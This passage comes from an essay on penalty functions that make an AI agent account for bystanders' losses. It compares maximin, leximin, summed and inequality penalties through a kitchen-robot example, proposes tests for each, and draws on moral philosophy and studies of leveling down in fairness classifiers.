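Han and colleagues prove an exception. If the error measure is strictly convex, the average of two different models has a lower error than the average of their errors. A needlessly bad model then can't be optimal, because averaging it with the better model would reduce every group's error, including the worst group's. This argument doesn't apply to the robot, because it can't average A and B. If it tosses a coin between them, Ana loses 10 either way.

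Han and colleagues also give a measured example of how far a group below the maximum can fall. They predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone, which was about ten times as informative for the non-white workers. One method they tried minimizes the largest regret, meaning the gap between a group's error and the lowest error it could have had. For non-white workers, the model achieved 82% of the possible improvement over simply predicting the average income. For white workers, it was worse than predicting the average, by 74% of the improvement possible for them. If the white workers' possible improvement is 1 and the non-white workers' is 10, the regrets are about 1.7 and 1.8. The white workers' error doesn't affect the objective until the two regrets are equal, and it had risen almost to that point. Allowing this error did make the predictions better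 for the non-white workers.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) make the same objection in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that maximizing the lowest utility often leads to inefficient solutions because only the lowest utility counts. This approach can also appear to require misleadingly little sacrifice. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) compared lending rules on a German credit dataset. The lender could keep about 98% of its maximum utility when they measured fairness by the welfare of the worst-off group, but less than 75% when they required equal welfare across groups. Part of the difference is probably that the worst-off measure sets no requirement for the other groups' welfare.

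### Subtracting the unavoidable part of a loss

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, consider groups whose error is high only because their data contain little information. They estimate the lowest error achievable for each group, subtract it from the group's actual error, and minimize the largest excess. On a set of 128,680 breast-exam records, their worst-group error was 1.05, compared with 2.44 to 3.69 for three existing methods. They also changed the model's architecture, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the subtraction. Subtracting poor estimates can make results worse. In a test on heart patients from four hospitals, with no medical features shared between hospitals, their largest excess was 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the alternatives. Konti and colleagues think the smallest hospitals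 had too few patients for reliable estimates.

A designer could try the same thing in the kitchen by subtracting each student's smallest possible loss among the options that produce a dinner, which is 8 for Ana and 0 for everyone else. The largest excess is then 2 in A, 9 in B and 8 in C. At β = 1 the total rewards are 18 for A and 12 for both B and C, so the robot chooses A. Ana's unavoidable loss no longer keeps the other students' losses from affecting the penalty. But once one of the other nine has lost 9, the rest can each lose 9 without increasing the penalty.

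### How to run the test

The quickest check is to test the penalty function without running the agent. The designer can give it two lists of losses, one with 10 for Ana and 0 for everyone else, and one with 10 for Ana and 9 for everyone else. If the two penalties are equal, the function is ignoring the smaller losses. With a more complicated penalty, the designer can raise each loss slightly in turn and record how much the penalty changes.

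A trained agent may not behave as its penalty implies, so it needs a test of its own. Set up a kitchen in which every dinner costs Ana a fixed amount, M. Add a shortcut that raises the task reward by g and costs Ben x. With a maximin penalty, the robot should take the shortcut whenever x is below M + g/β. With a summed penalty, it should do so only when x is below g/β, whatever Ana loses. For g = 1 and β = 1, the robot should take the shortcut up to these losses for Ben:

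| Ana's unavoidable loss | Maximin penalty | Summed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 |

The procedure is:

1. Train the robot with M = 10 and with x varying between 0 and 15 from episode to episode. The robot must be able to observe x.
2. Record how often it takes the shortcut at each value of x.
3. Repeat with M = 5 and M = 0.
4. Repeat with β = 0, to confirm that the robot can find the shortcut and takes it when nothing discourages it.

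If the point at which the robot stops taking the shortcut rises one for one with Ana's loss, the robot is ignoring every loss below the largest. If that point stays at 1, the robot is counting Ben's loss in full. A robot that takes the shortcut at every value of x, even when Ana loses nothing, has some other problem, such as a poor estimate of Ben's value function. The gain g should be small but above zero. At zero, a maximin agent is indifferent to the shortcut, so its behavior may vary arbitrarily from one training run to the next. Several runs with different random seeds are advisable whatever the value of g.

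During training and after deployment, the designer should log every bystander's loss in every episode. A log of only the maximum has 10 for both A and B. With all ten numbers, the designer can also compute the total and count how many people lost something.

Another experiment by Alamdari and colleagues shows why the full list matters. Three agents had to cross a grid to an exit, and agent 2 had a garden on the shortest path. Agent 1 gave agent 2 a coefficient of 10 and gave itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1. It took a penalty of 50 to build a fence that kept everyone out of the garden. The fence also forced agent 3 to take a longer route, and a log of only agent 2's losses would not have included that loss.

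## Testing how much harm to many the penalty accepts to spare one

The maximin penalty fails to deter the robot from harming nine students in option B, but in option C it causes the harm. A and C both earn a task reward of 20, so a robot without a penalty would have no preference between them. With a maximin penalty it prefers C, in which Ana loses 8 instead of 10 and the other nine students lose 8 each instead of nothing. Choosing C spares Ana 2 units of harm and adds 72 units for the others, or 36 for each unit spared.

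### Why the ratio has no upper limit

Suppose Ana loses M under one option and nobody else loses anything. Call this the concentrated option. Under the spread option, Ana loses a little less, M − g, and each of m other students loses the same amount as she does. The largest loss is lower by g under the spread option, so the maximin penalty favors it. The harm to the others for each unit that Ana is spared is

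m · (M − g) / g

This grows without limit as m rises. It also grows without limit as g shrinks, even if the number of students stays the same. For M = 10:

| Other students | Ana is spared | Total loss of the others | Harm per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 999 | 2 | 7,992 | 3,996 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 89.1 | 891 |
| 999 | 0.1 | 9,890.1 | 98,901 |

The penalty limits how much each of the others can lose, since the robot gains nothing by spreading the harm once somebody else's loss reaches M. It doesn't limit how many people can lose that much.

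Raising the caring coefficient β makes things worse. With equal task rewards, C's score exceeds A's by 2β. Suppose the robot could cook a better dinner in option A, worth 23. At β = 1, A scores 13 and C scores 12, so the robot chooses A. At β = 2, A scores 3 and C scores 4, so it chooses C. A designer who doubled β to make the robot more careful would get a worse dinner and 70 more units of total loss. Leximin also prefers C to A, because it satisfies Hammond equity, the principle that a gain to the worse-off of two people justifies any loss to the other, as long as the other remains better off.

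Unequal weights in a summed reward can produce the same pattern. In the garden experiment by Alamdari and colleagues, agent 2 lost 20 when someone walked through its garden. Agent 1 walked straight through when its coefficient for agent 2 was 0 and went around when the coefficient was 1. It built a fence, which forced agent 3 onto a longer route, only when the coefficient was 10. If the fence saved agent 2 from one intrusion, it prevented a loss of 20, which counted as 200 after multiplying by the coefficient. Ignoring agent 3's extra steps, any coefficient above 2.5 would have been enough to outweigh the penalty of 50 for building the fence.

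But a weighted sum, unlike maximin, caps the total loss agent 1 will impose on others to spare agent 2 one unit. With a coefficient of 10 for agent 2 and 1 for everyone else, the cap is 10 units, however many others there are. A designer who finds that too high can lower the coefficient, but the maximin penalty has no equivalent setting.

### How to run the test

The test gives the robot two ways to cook the same dinner, with the same task reward. In the concentrated option Ana loses 10, and in the spread option she loses 8 and each of m other students loses y. The tester raises m while holding Ana's gain from the spread option at 2, and records whether the robot ever switches to the concentrated option.

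With a maximin penalty, the robot should choose the spread option whenever y is below 10, regardless of m. With a summed penalty, it should do so only when m · y is below 2.

| Loss of each other student | Most others before a summed penalty stops favoring the spread option | The same for a maximin penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 4 | No limit |
| 1 | 2 | No limit |
| 8 | 0 | No limit |

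At exactly 20, 4 or 2 others, the summed penalty is the same for both options. The small values of y matter because neither robot switches if the tester uses only a loss of 8, as in option C. A robot with a summed penalty then chooses the concentrated option from the start, and a robot with a maximin penalty never chooses it.

As in the earlier test, the designer should start with the penalty function, comparing its value for one loss of 10 with its values for ten, a hundred and a thousand losses of 8. When testing the trained robot, the designer should vary both m and y between episodes. Testing some values of m well above those in training is also useful, though a network trained with only ten students may behave strangely with five hundred.

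The tester can also measure how strongly the robot prefers the spread option by raising the task reward of the concentrated option until the robot switches to it. With a maximin penalty and y no higher than 8, the bonus needed is 2β, whether there is one other student or a thousand. If the bonus shrinks as m rises, the number of people has some effect on the robot's choice.

The losses in this test should be fixed, because random ones can produce a misleading switch. Suppose each of the others loses 6 with a probability of two thirds and 12 with a probability of one third, which averages 8. With one other student, the expected largest loss is about 9.3, and the robot chooses the spread option. With two, it is about 10.2, and the robot switches. It switches because a larger group is more likely to include someone who loses 12, not because it gives weight to the number of students harmed.

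### Harsanyi's critique

Whether the robot ought to switch is an ethical question that people have debated for half a century. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a review of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, attacked maximin as a way of both choosing under uncertainty and deciding between people.

His example for uncertainty is a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, but the flight to Chicago might crash. Maximin compares the worst possible outcomes, so it requires the dull job, however small the chance of a crash. Someone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. This is a good argument against the worst-case reward that Alamdari and colleagues defined, but not against a penalty that first averages the guesses about each bystander.

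Harsanyi's examples about people are aimed at Rawls's difference principle:

- Two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off.
- A society can spend a surplus on advanced mathematics for someone with exceptional talent, or on training that would bring a trivial improvement to someone with a severe intellectual disability. The difference principle requires the training.
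- A very expensive treatment would slightly improve one disabled person's condition, but paying for it would deprive others of higher education. The difference principle requires the treatment, no matter how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it.

A penalty on losses handles all three examples differently, because it doesn't depend on how well off people are. If the baseline is each patient's prospects before the pneumonia, the otherwise healthy patient stands to lose decades and the other a few months, so the maximin penalty favors treating the otherwise healthy patient, as Harsanyi would. In the mathematics example, nobody falls below where they started, so the penalty is zero either way. In the last example, the would-be students are the ones who lose something, so the penalty protects them.

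His general objection still applies, though. He complained that the difference principle gives one person's interest absolute priority, even if it is minor and everyone else has something very important at stake. The maximin penalty gives the same priority to whoever has the largest loss, which leads to options A and C.

Rawls knew about such implications and defended them with Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. On his view, we treat someone as a means if we put their interests second because others would benefit more. Harsanyi found this forced. He thought that using someone as a means is using their body or abilities in the service of others, which is different from denying them resources they had no prior right to. He added that the argument also applies to Rawls's own view, since if it is wrong to neglect one person's unimportant need for the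 sake of another's important one, it must be worse to neglect an important need for the sake of an unimportant one. In the kitchen example, anyone who says that choosing option A uses Ana for the sake of the other nine has to explain why taking 8 from each of them to save her 2 doesn't use them.

Rawls also warned against relying on counterexamples, since every theory is probably wrong somewhere and the question is how often. Harsanyi agreed that the difference principle and utilitarianism would recommend much the same thing in most everyday situations. But he thought we should compare two theories by looking at the cases where they disagree, and that a counterexample to a theory's most basic principle is much more damaging than one to a detail. Harsanyi's view seems right for an AI agent. Counterexamples are also a worry because an agent trained to maximize its reward will look for ways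 to reduce the largest loss, so it may find options like C even if they are rare.

### Scanlon's transmitter room

*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) quotes the best-known example on the other side, from Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would require turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon says we should rescue him now, no matter how many people are watching.

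A robot with a summed penalty would leave Jones there if the audience were large enough. If an hour of shocks is a loss of 100 and missing fifteen minutes of football is a loss of 0.01, the robot stops favoring the rescue at 10,000 viewers. With a maximin penalty, it rescues him however large the audience is. Most people would probably agree that it should.

The example is persuasive because each viewer loses so little compared with Jones. The students' losses are much closer, at 10 for Ana and 8 for each of the others. To get the same proportions in the transmitter room, suppose that either Jones suffers shocks for an hour, or Jones and every viewer suffer them for 48 minutes. The maximin penalty favors the 48 minutes for everyone, whether there are nine viewers or a hundred million. Scanlon's judgment about a football match doesn't support that choice.

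The relevant comparison is between g, the amount the one person is spared, and y, the amount each of the others loses. In Scanlon's example, g is 100 and y is 0.01, so the example supports sparing the one when y is far smaller than g. Between A and C, g is 2 and y is 8. The maximin penalty doesn't depend on how y compares with g, because it favors sparing the one whenever y is below M, the loss that person would otherwise suffer.

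Public policy includes cases of both kinds. Sakamoto thinks it good for a society to share the cost of a very expensive drug that greatly helps a few patients with a rare disease, since everyone else loses only a little. He also notes that an adjustment for a disabled person generally doesn't count as reasonable if it brings a small gain but places an excessive burden on the people around them. A designer who uses the maximin penalty can't treat these two cases differently.

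### Norcross on headaches and deaths

Many people who agree with Scanlon about Jones would also say that no number of headaches is as bad as one death. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that this is a mistake. He claims that one death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, that those mutilations are less bad than a larger number of some lesser injury, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If "less bad than" is transitive (when x is less bad than y and y is less bad than z, x is less bad than z), then one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches.

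Anyone who rejects this argument but keeps transitivity has to find a step on the scale where one misfortune is worse than any number of the next milder one. Death is the most likely candidate, but Norcross asks whether anyone really believes that a single death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, lives and value*, does defend a break of some kind, arguing from an account of human well-being that no number of headaches can outweigh the loss of a good life.

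The maximin penalty implies a much stronger claim than Dorsey's. Norcross calls it "wildly implausible" that anything worse than a mild headache is worse than any number of mild headaches. That claim would make one person's mildly sprained ankle worse than billions of headaches. The maximin penalty ranks them the same way if a sprain is a larger loss than a headache. A designer can agree with Dorsey about death and still reject the penalty's ranking of sprains and headaches, or of A and C.

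Norcross also tries to make his conclusion about deaths and headaches less shocking by comparing it to speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very likely save many lives each year, and the main benefit of higher limits is convenience. Yet most people think there is no obligation to impose the lower limit. Norcross argues that it doesn't matter morally that nobody knows who the victims of higher limits are. In his example, a governor has the few survivors of a disaster killed, and it makes no moral difference whether the governor records their names first or bombs the city without finding out who they were.

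In Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, he sets out three judgments that many people accept:

1. One premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches that last a day.
2. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
3. It is better for five million people each to run that risk than for each of them to have such a headache.

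If "better than" is transitive, the last two judgments imply that one death is better than five million headaches, which contradicts the first. Norcross keeps transitivity and gives up the first judgment, so he concludes that most people are already committed to letting enough headaches outweigh a death.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) reply in *Quantifying Harm* that there is no cycle, because Norcross supports his judgments with two different kinds of risk. He compares headaches with the risk five million people take by driving to a shop for medicine, and he compares a death with the risk poisonous gas poses to a city. People drive every day without dying, so they treat the risk of driving as practically zero, but they give a frightening new risk more weight than its probability warrants. Beckers and colleagues represent this with a weighting function that replaces each probability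 with the weight people give it, and then they average the harms.

This plausibly explains why people accept all three judgments, but it is a weaker reason for a designer to build them into a penalty, since five people die on average in both stories. Beckers and colleagues also suppose that driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident per trip, and that driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. They show that giving such small probabilities zero weight reproduces most people's preference for the faster speed. But over five million trips, the faster speed causes 2.5 more deaths on average, and a penalty with that weighting would count none of them. Beckers and colleagues leave open how far a policymaker should follow people's actual weightings, but they suspect that some underweighting is legitimate, because people value being able to drive when they like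 as part of a normal life.

A maximin penalty avoids the cycle by rejecting the second judgment. If the five million risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is about 99.3%. The expected largest loss is then about 0.993 of a death, slightly less than one certain death. The largest expected loss for any one person is a millionth of a death. Under either measure, the agent will impose the risk on five million people, five of whom will die on average, to save one person from certain death.

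### A rule that rescues Jones and rejects option C

It is natural to want a rule that rescues Jones from the transmitter room but chooses A over C. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden showed in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) that it is surprisingly hard to have both. They considered rankings of how well off people are, and these conditions:

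- **Minimal non-aggregation:** a large enough gain to the worst-off person, who is below some threshold, outweighs a small enough loss to each of the best-off people, who stay above a higher threshold. It doesn't matter how many of them there are.
- **Minimal aggregation:** for at least one size of population, large enough gains to everyone else outweigh a small enough loss to one person.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone is worse off in one outcome, it ranks lower.
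- **Pigou-Dalton transfer:** moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without making the recipient the better-off of the two, doesn't make things worse.
- **Replication invariance:** if every person in two outcomes is replaced by the same number of identical copies, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same.

No transitive ranking satisfies all five conditions. Anyone who gives up minimal aggregation and keeps the other four ends up with maximin or a refinement of it, such as leximin. So conditions that look harmless can lead a person who starts with nothing stronger than Scanlon's judgment about Jones to a rule that prefers C to A.

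In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne illustrate the conflict with 500 people, 100 at a level of 0 and 400 at 200. Suppose that raising one of the 100 by 3 justifies lowering each of the 400 by 1. Doing this once for each of the 100 leaves them at 3 and the 400 at 100. Every step was an improvement, so the end can't be worse than the start.

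In a group of five with one person at 3 and four at 100, minimal aggregation allows us to say that it would be better if the one dropped to 0 and the four rose to 200. The 500 people at the end are 100 copies of this group, and making the same change in every copy would return them to the start. By replication invariance, the start is better than the end, which contradicts the conclusion from the hundred steps.

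Each of those steps resembles the rescue of Jones. One rescue makes every viewer miss fifteen minutes of football, and a hundred rescues make every viewer miss 25 hours. An agent that makes many such decisions can impose large losses on everybody, even though each choice looked reasonable. Asking only which options are permissible, instead of ranking them all, doesn't solve the problem. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that similar conditions rule out all 101 stages from start to end if they are all available at once.

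One way to escape is to compare complaints between two options at a time, as in Otsuka's objection to option C, and choose the option against which the largest complaint is smaller. This rescues Jones too. But Fleurbaey and colleagues show that such comparisons can go around in a circle. A simple version needs only three students:

| Option | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Cleo's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
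| X | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Y beats X, because Ana's complaint against X is 4 and Cleo's against Y is 3. Z beats Y, because Ben's complaint against Y is 4 and Cleo's against Z is 3. But X beats Z, because Cleo's complaint against Z is 6 and nobody's complaint against X is more than 4. A penalty assigns each option a number. If Y's penalty is lower than X's and Z's is lower than Y's, then Z's must also be lower than X's, so no penalty of this kind can reproduce all three comparisons.

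Sakamoto instead asks how many people must gain before their gains outweigh one person's small loss. A fixed number, such as a thousand, conflicts with minimal non-aggregation even without assuming Pigou-Dalton transfer or replication invariance, but a fixed share of the population, such as 90%, is compatible with it. A designer who wants some limited aggregation should therefore run the test with groups of different sizes to check whether the robot switches at a particular number or proportion of students.

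These theorems have less force for a robot that always serves the same ten students. They concern levels of well-being, which correspond to losses only if everyone has the same baseline. They also assume that the ranking covers every possible distribution, most of which will never arise in a kitchen. A designer can also give up replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues mention one rule without it, the geometric Gini, which doubles the weight with each step from the best-off person to the worst-off.

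Applied to losses, the rule gives the larger of two losses a weight of 2 and the smaller a weight of 1. If two students can lose 5 each, or one can lose 7 and the other nothing, the penalties are 15 and 14, so the robot lets one student lose 7. With two copies of each student, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, from the largest loss to the smallest. The penalties become 75 and 84, so the robot now takes 5 from everyone. Testing such a rule on a small group can therefore give the wrong answer for a larger one, and the designer has to repeat the test with as many bystanders as the robot will affect.

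## Testing for leveling down: harm that helps no one

Ana at least gains when the robot chooses option C over option A, but no student gains when it chooses option B over A. Ana loses 10 under both A and B, and the other nine students each lose 9 under B instead of nothing. A designer who dislikes seeing Ana singled out might still favor B because it treats the students more equally. Choosing B for that reason would be leveling down, which means making better-off people worse off without making anyone better off.

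### Parfit's objection

Derek Parfit named the Levelling Down Objection in *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995). It is an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. Many people dislike inequality only for its effects, such as envy or the power it gives some people over others, and the objection doesn't apply to them. To separate these views, Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other. People in one half have a well-being level of 100, and people in the other have 200. The inequality between the halves has no effects, so anyone who thinks it is bad must think it is bad in itself.

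On that view, removing inequality is always an improvement in one way, however it happens. If some people are blind, the view implies that it would be in one way better if everyone were, even though this would do nothing for those who are already blind. Egalitarians can agree that blinding people would be wrong, since they usually value other things besides equality. Parfit makes the stronger objection that nothing about it would be good. He thought this objection had great force but wasn't decisive.

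Someone who gives up the view can instead hold that inequality is unjust only when somebody is responsible for it, and that we have a reason to remove it only if this helps the worse-off. Another alternative is what Parfit calls the Priority View, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. He compares the worse-off to people high up a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. Similarly, the Priority View gives extra weight to people at a low level, whether or not anyone else is better off. On this view, nobody's loss can count as an improvement. Parfit regards Rawls's difference principle as an extreme version of the Priority View.

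Parfit's objection isn't aimed at the maximin penalty either, because that penalty depends on the size of the largest loss and not on the gap between losses. But the penalty doesn't rule out leveling down.

### Three answers to the same choice

Suppose B's task reward drops from 21 to 20, the same as A's, so that the two options differ only in the harm they cause.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Preferred option |
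|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality penalty (largest loss minus smallest) | 10 | 1 | B |
| Maximin penalty (largest loss) | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Leximin (losses from largest to smallest) | 10, 0, 0, … | 10, 9, 9, … | A |

The summed penalty agrees with leximin here, since the total loss is 10 in A and 91 in B.

Parfit found the same three answers in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls considers whether it is better for two people to be at the same level, or for one to be at that level and the other higher. In one passage he prefers equality, and in his diagram the two outcomes are equally good. Elsewhere he writes that the difference principle is compatible with efficiency, which implies that the unequal outcome is better. Parfit thinks this last answer is Rawls's real view, because people who didn't know which position they would occupy would choose the outcome with the extra benefit, in case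 it came to them.

With an inequality penalty, the robot has a positive reason to do harm. At a caring coefficient of 1, A scores 10 and B scores 19, so the robot would give up almost 9 units of task reward to harm the other nine students by using up food it didn't need. The penalty also doesn't limit harm that falls on everyone equally. If all ten students lose 50, the gap is zero and the robot keeps its full task reward.

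### Why indifference is still dangerous

A robot has to choose between two outcomes even when its rule ranks them as equally good. If it breaks ties at random, it will choose B on about half of all evenings. Each time, the nine students lose a total of 81 and no one benefits, so the losses over a hundred evenings come to about 4,050. Many programs instead choose whichever tied option comes first in a list, in which case whether the students lose food depends on the order in which a programmer wrote the options.

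Exact ties are rare, but the smallest gain in task reward is also enough to make a maximin robot choose the more harmful option, and sparing people usually takes some effort. Once it expects Ana to lose 10, the robot will leave the fridge door open to save a single step, letting everyone else's milk go bad. Small errors in its estimates of the task reward can also determine whether it does harm.

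A maximin robot won't take an extra step to do harm that helps no one, so it leaves the milk alone if pouring it away would require one. It could still harm the students through neglect, whereas a robot with an inequality penalty would harm them on purpose.

### Temkin's reply

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin defends the view that inequality is bad in itself. He thinks the leveling down objection gets most of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation can't be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for no one in any respect. He argues that this principle conflicts with common ideas about justice. Suppose saints fare equally well in two outcomes, but the wicked fare better than the saints only in the second. The second outcome is worse for no one, yet many people would think it worse in one respect.

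If the Slogan is false, an outcome can also be worse in one respect because it is unequal. Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. But he doesn't think we should blind anybody, because equality isn't all that matters.

Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, describes another defense, by Tom Christiano. Christiano argues that anyone who values equal welfare must also think more welfare is better than less, so leveling down isn't an improvement even in egalitarian terms. Parfit (2012) argues that reaching the right overall verdict isn't enough for an egalitarian, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

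For a designer, the overall verdict matters much more, because the agent acts on a single total. Temkin's reply therefore lets a designer include inequality in the penalty, as a motion planner developed in Munich for self-driving cars does, as long as something else outweighs it. But the reply doesn't settle how much weight inequality should have.

Suppose the penalty is the total loss plus w times the gap between the largest and smallest losses. Option A has a penalty of 10 + 10w and option B has a penalty of 91 + w, so the robot levels down from A to B if w is above 9. In other cases a much smaller weight is enough. If nine students lose 10 and Ben loses nothing, harming Ben by 1 adds 1 to the total and takes 1 off the gap, which lowers the penalty if w is above 1. If w is below 1, leveling down never lowers the penalty, because the gap can't shrink by more than the harm added. Parfit made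 a similar point about egalitarians who think the benefits to the better-off always outweigh the added inequality. Their position is coherent because a large increase in inequality that hurts nobody must come with large benefits.

The result depends on using the total loss. If the penalty is instead the largest loss plus w times the gap, it is 10 + 10w for A and 10 + w for B. The robot then levels down at any positive w, because the largest loss is the same in both options and only the gap differs.

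A designer may not need a term for inequality. O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that inequality is bad because it stigmatizes people, lets some dominate others, and weakens self-respect, and that there is no need to also call it bad in itself. A designer can include these effects in the bystanders' value functions. Suppose being the only one whose food is gone humiliates Ana, and this adds 2 to her loss. She then loses 12 in A and 10 in B, so choosing B is no longer leveling down, because it helps her. The summed penalty still favors A, by 12 to 91. But the maximin penalty now favors B, by 10 to 12, so modeling Ana's feelings more accurately would lead the robot to harm nine people.

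### Maximin as a balance of equality and efficiency

Some defenders of maximin present it as a compromise. It permits inequality when everyone gains, which is efficient, and otherwise keeps people as equal as possible. In 2005 Bertil Tungodden and Peter Vallentyne gave this idea a proof. In terms of losses, and assuming that all the students start from the same level, their main conditions are:

- An outcome is less just if someone loses more by it and no one loses less (strong Pareto).
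- If strong Pareto can't rank two outcomes, even after reassigning the losses among the students, the more equal one is more just.
- An outcome in which everyone loses the same is more equal than one in which they don't.

If the ranking is also transitive and covers every possible distribution, it must agree with maximin whenever the largest losses differ.

The proof assumes very little about what "equal" means, and the argument fails if we assume more. Suppose one dinner causes Ana a loss of 8.1 and the other nine students a loss of 7.9 each, while another causes Ana and Ben a loss of 8 each and the other eight students no loss. Strong Pareto can't rank the dinners, because the first has the higher largest loss and the second has the higher second-largest loss. The first is clearly more equal, so the second condition makes it more just. But maximin ranks it lower, because its largest loss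 is 8.1 rather than 8. The conditions therefore contradict one another and can't support maximin or any other rule.

To escape this objection, a defender would need a measure of equality that never produces such a pair. All the standard measures of inequality, including the Gini index used for incomes, produce such pairs. Under a measure that avoided them, a tiny difference between the two worst-off people would have to outweigh any amount of inequality among the rest.

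Maximin may well choose the better dinner here, since the students lose 16 in total from the second dinner and 79.2 from the first. But concern for equality can't be the reason for the choice. The maximin penalty doesn't guarantee efficiency either, because it violates strong Pareto. Leximin satisfies strong Pareto, but it ranks these two dinners as maximin does, so it isn't a compromise between efficiency and equality. A defender of either rule has to argue that the person with the largest loss deserves priority. A designer who cares about both equality and efficiency can give each an explicit weight and then check whether the weight on equality is large enough to cause leveling down.

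### A group penalty that rewards harm

Beckers and colleagues propose a rule that looks much safer than a pure inequality penalty. They point out that a policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems worse if the victims all belong to one poor minority than if they are selected at random. So they add up everyone's harm and add a fixed penalty, α, if some group's average harm exceeds the population average by a set threshold. (They call this threshold β, but it is unrelated to the caring coefficient.) The designer lists the protected groups in advance, and a group can be a single person.

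Beckers and colleagues only sketch this rule, and the following calculation for the kitchen is not theirs. It treats Ana as a protected group, with a threshold of 5 and an α of 100.

| Option | Total loss | Average loss | Ana's loss above the average | Added penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 9 | 100 | 110 |
| B | 91 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 91 |
| C | 80 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

A lower score is better, so with equal task rewards the robot prefers B to A. Ana loses 10 in both, but in B the robot avoids the penalty of 100 by harming the other nine students until her loss no longer stands out.

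The agent doesn't need to harm the nine students as much as in B. If it took a total of slightly more than 40 from them, or about 4.5 each, the average loss would rise to 5 and the score would fall to about 50. Listing every student as a protected group wouldn't prevent this, because each of the nine would still lose less than the average.

A smaller α reduces the incentive to level down. The robot prefers B to A only if α is above 81, and even the less harmful version of leveling down is no longer favored when α is below about 40. But Beckers and colleagues suggest that α can be large enough to guarantee that a policy with no disproportionately harmed group always ranks above one with such a group. With an α that large, the rule always favors leveling down when it is possible. If every available option harms some protected group disproportionately, each one incurs α, and the rule compares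 only totals.

The trouble arises because the penalty compares Ana with the average, which the robot can change by harming other people. A designer could instead add the penalty whenever Ana loses more than a fixed amount. If that amount is 9, the scores are 110 for A, 191 for B and 80 for C. The robot no longer gains by choosing B, because harming the others doesn't reduce Ana's loss. But it still prefers C to A, so the fixed limit doesn't stop it from harming nine people to spare one.

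### Leveling down in classifiers

Most of the evidence that leveling down happens in practice comes from classifiers. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes an imaginary system for predicting lung cancer. Its recall, the share of future cancer patients it flags as high risk, is lower for Black patients than for white patients. Its designers can raise recall for Black patients by flagging more of the uncertain cases, but this also produces more false alarms, and eventually there are too many. If a gap remains, they can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without detecting any more among Black patients.

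Designers can end up with such a system unintentionally, because a requirement of equal recall doesn't specify how high recall must be. Recall of 0% for everyone satisfies it as well as 100% does. Designers typically choose the most accurate model among those with close enough to equal recall. Changing a model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. So the way to close the gap with the least loss of accuracy is usually to raise recall in one group and lower it in the other.

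Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They acknowledge that a drop for the better-off group isn't leveling down if the other group's gain required it, and that the usual reports don't contain enough information to tell whether it did. They also cite clearer evidence from computer vision research by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most of the fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall while lowering average recall for every group.

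The results are different for data in tables, such as credit and court records. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on 44 tasks. Depending on the method, the share of disadvantaged groups who received the favorable decision rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while the share of advantaged groups who received it fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods transfer benefits from advantaged to disadvantaged groups and don't level down.

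But they also applied the best method to the disadvantaged groups only. Those groups still gained, the advantaged groups kept what they had, and overall accuracy was about the same. On average, the share of all people who received the favorable decision was only 0.01 higher than with the method applied to everyone. Much of the advantaged groups' loss was therefore avoidable, and in that sense it was leveling down. When places are strictly limited, though, the shortage can make some leveling down unavoidable. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates this from the leveling down that a fairness method causes.

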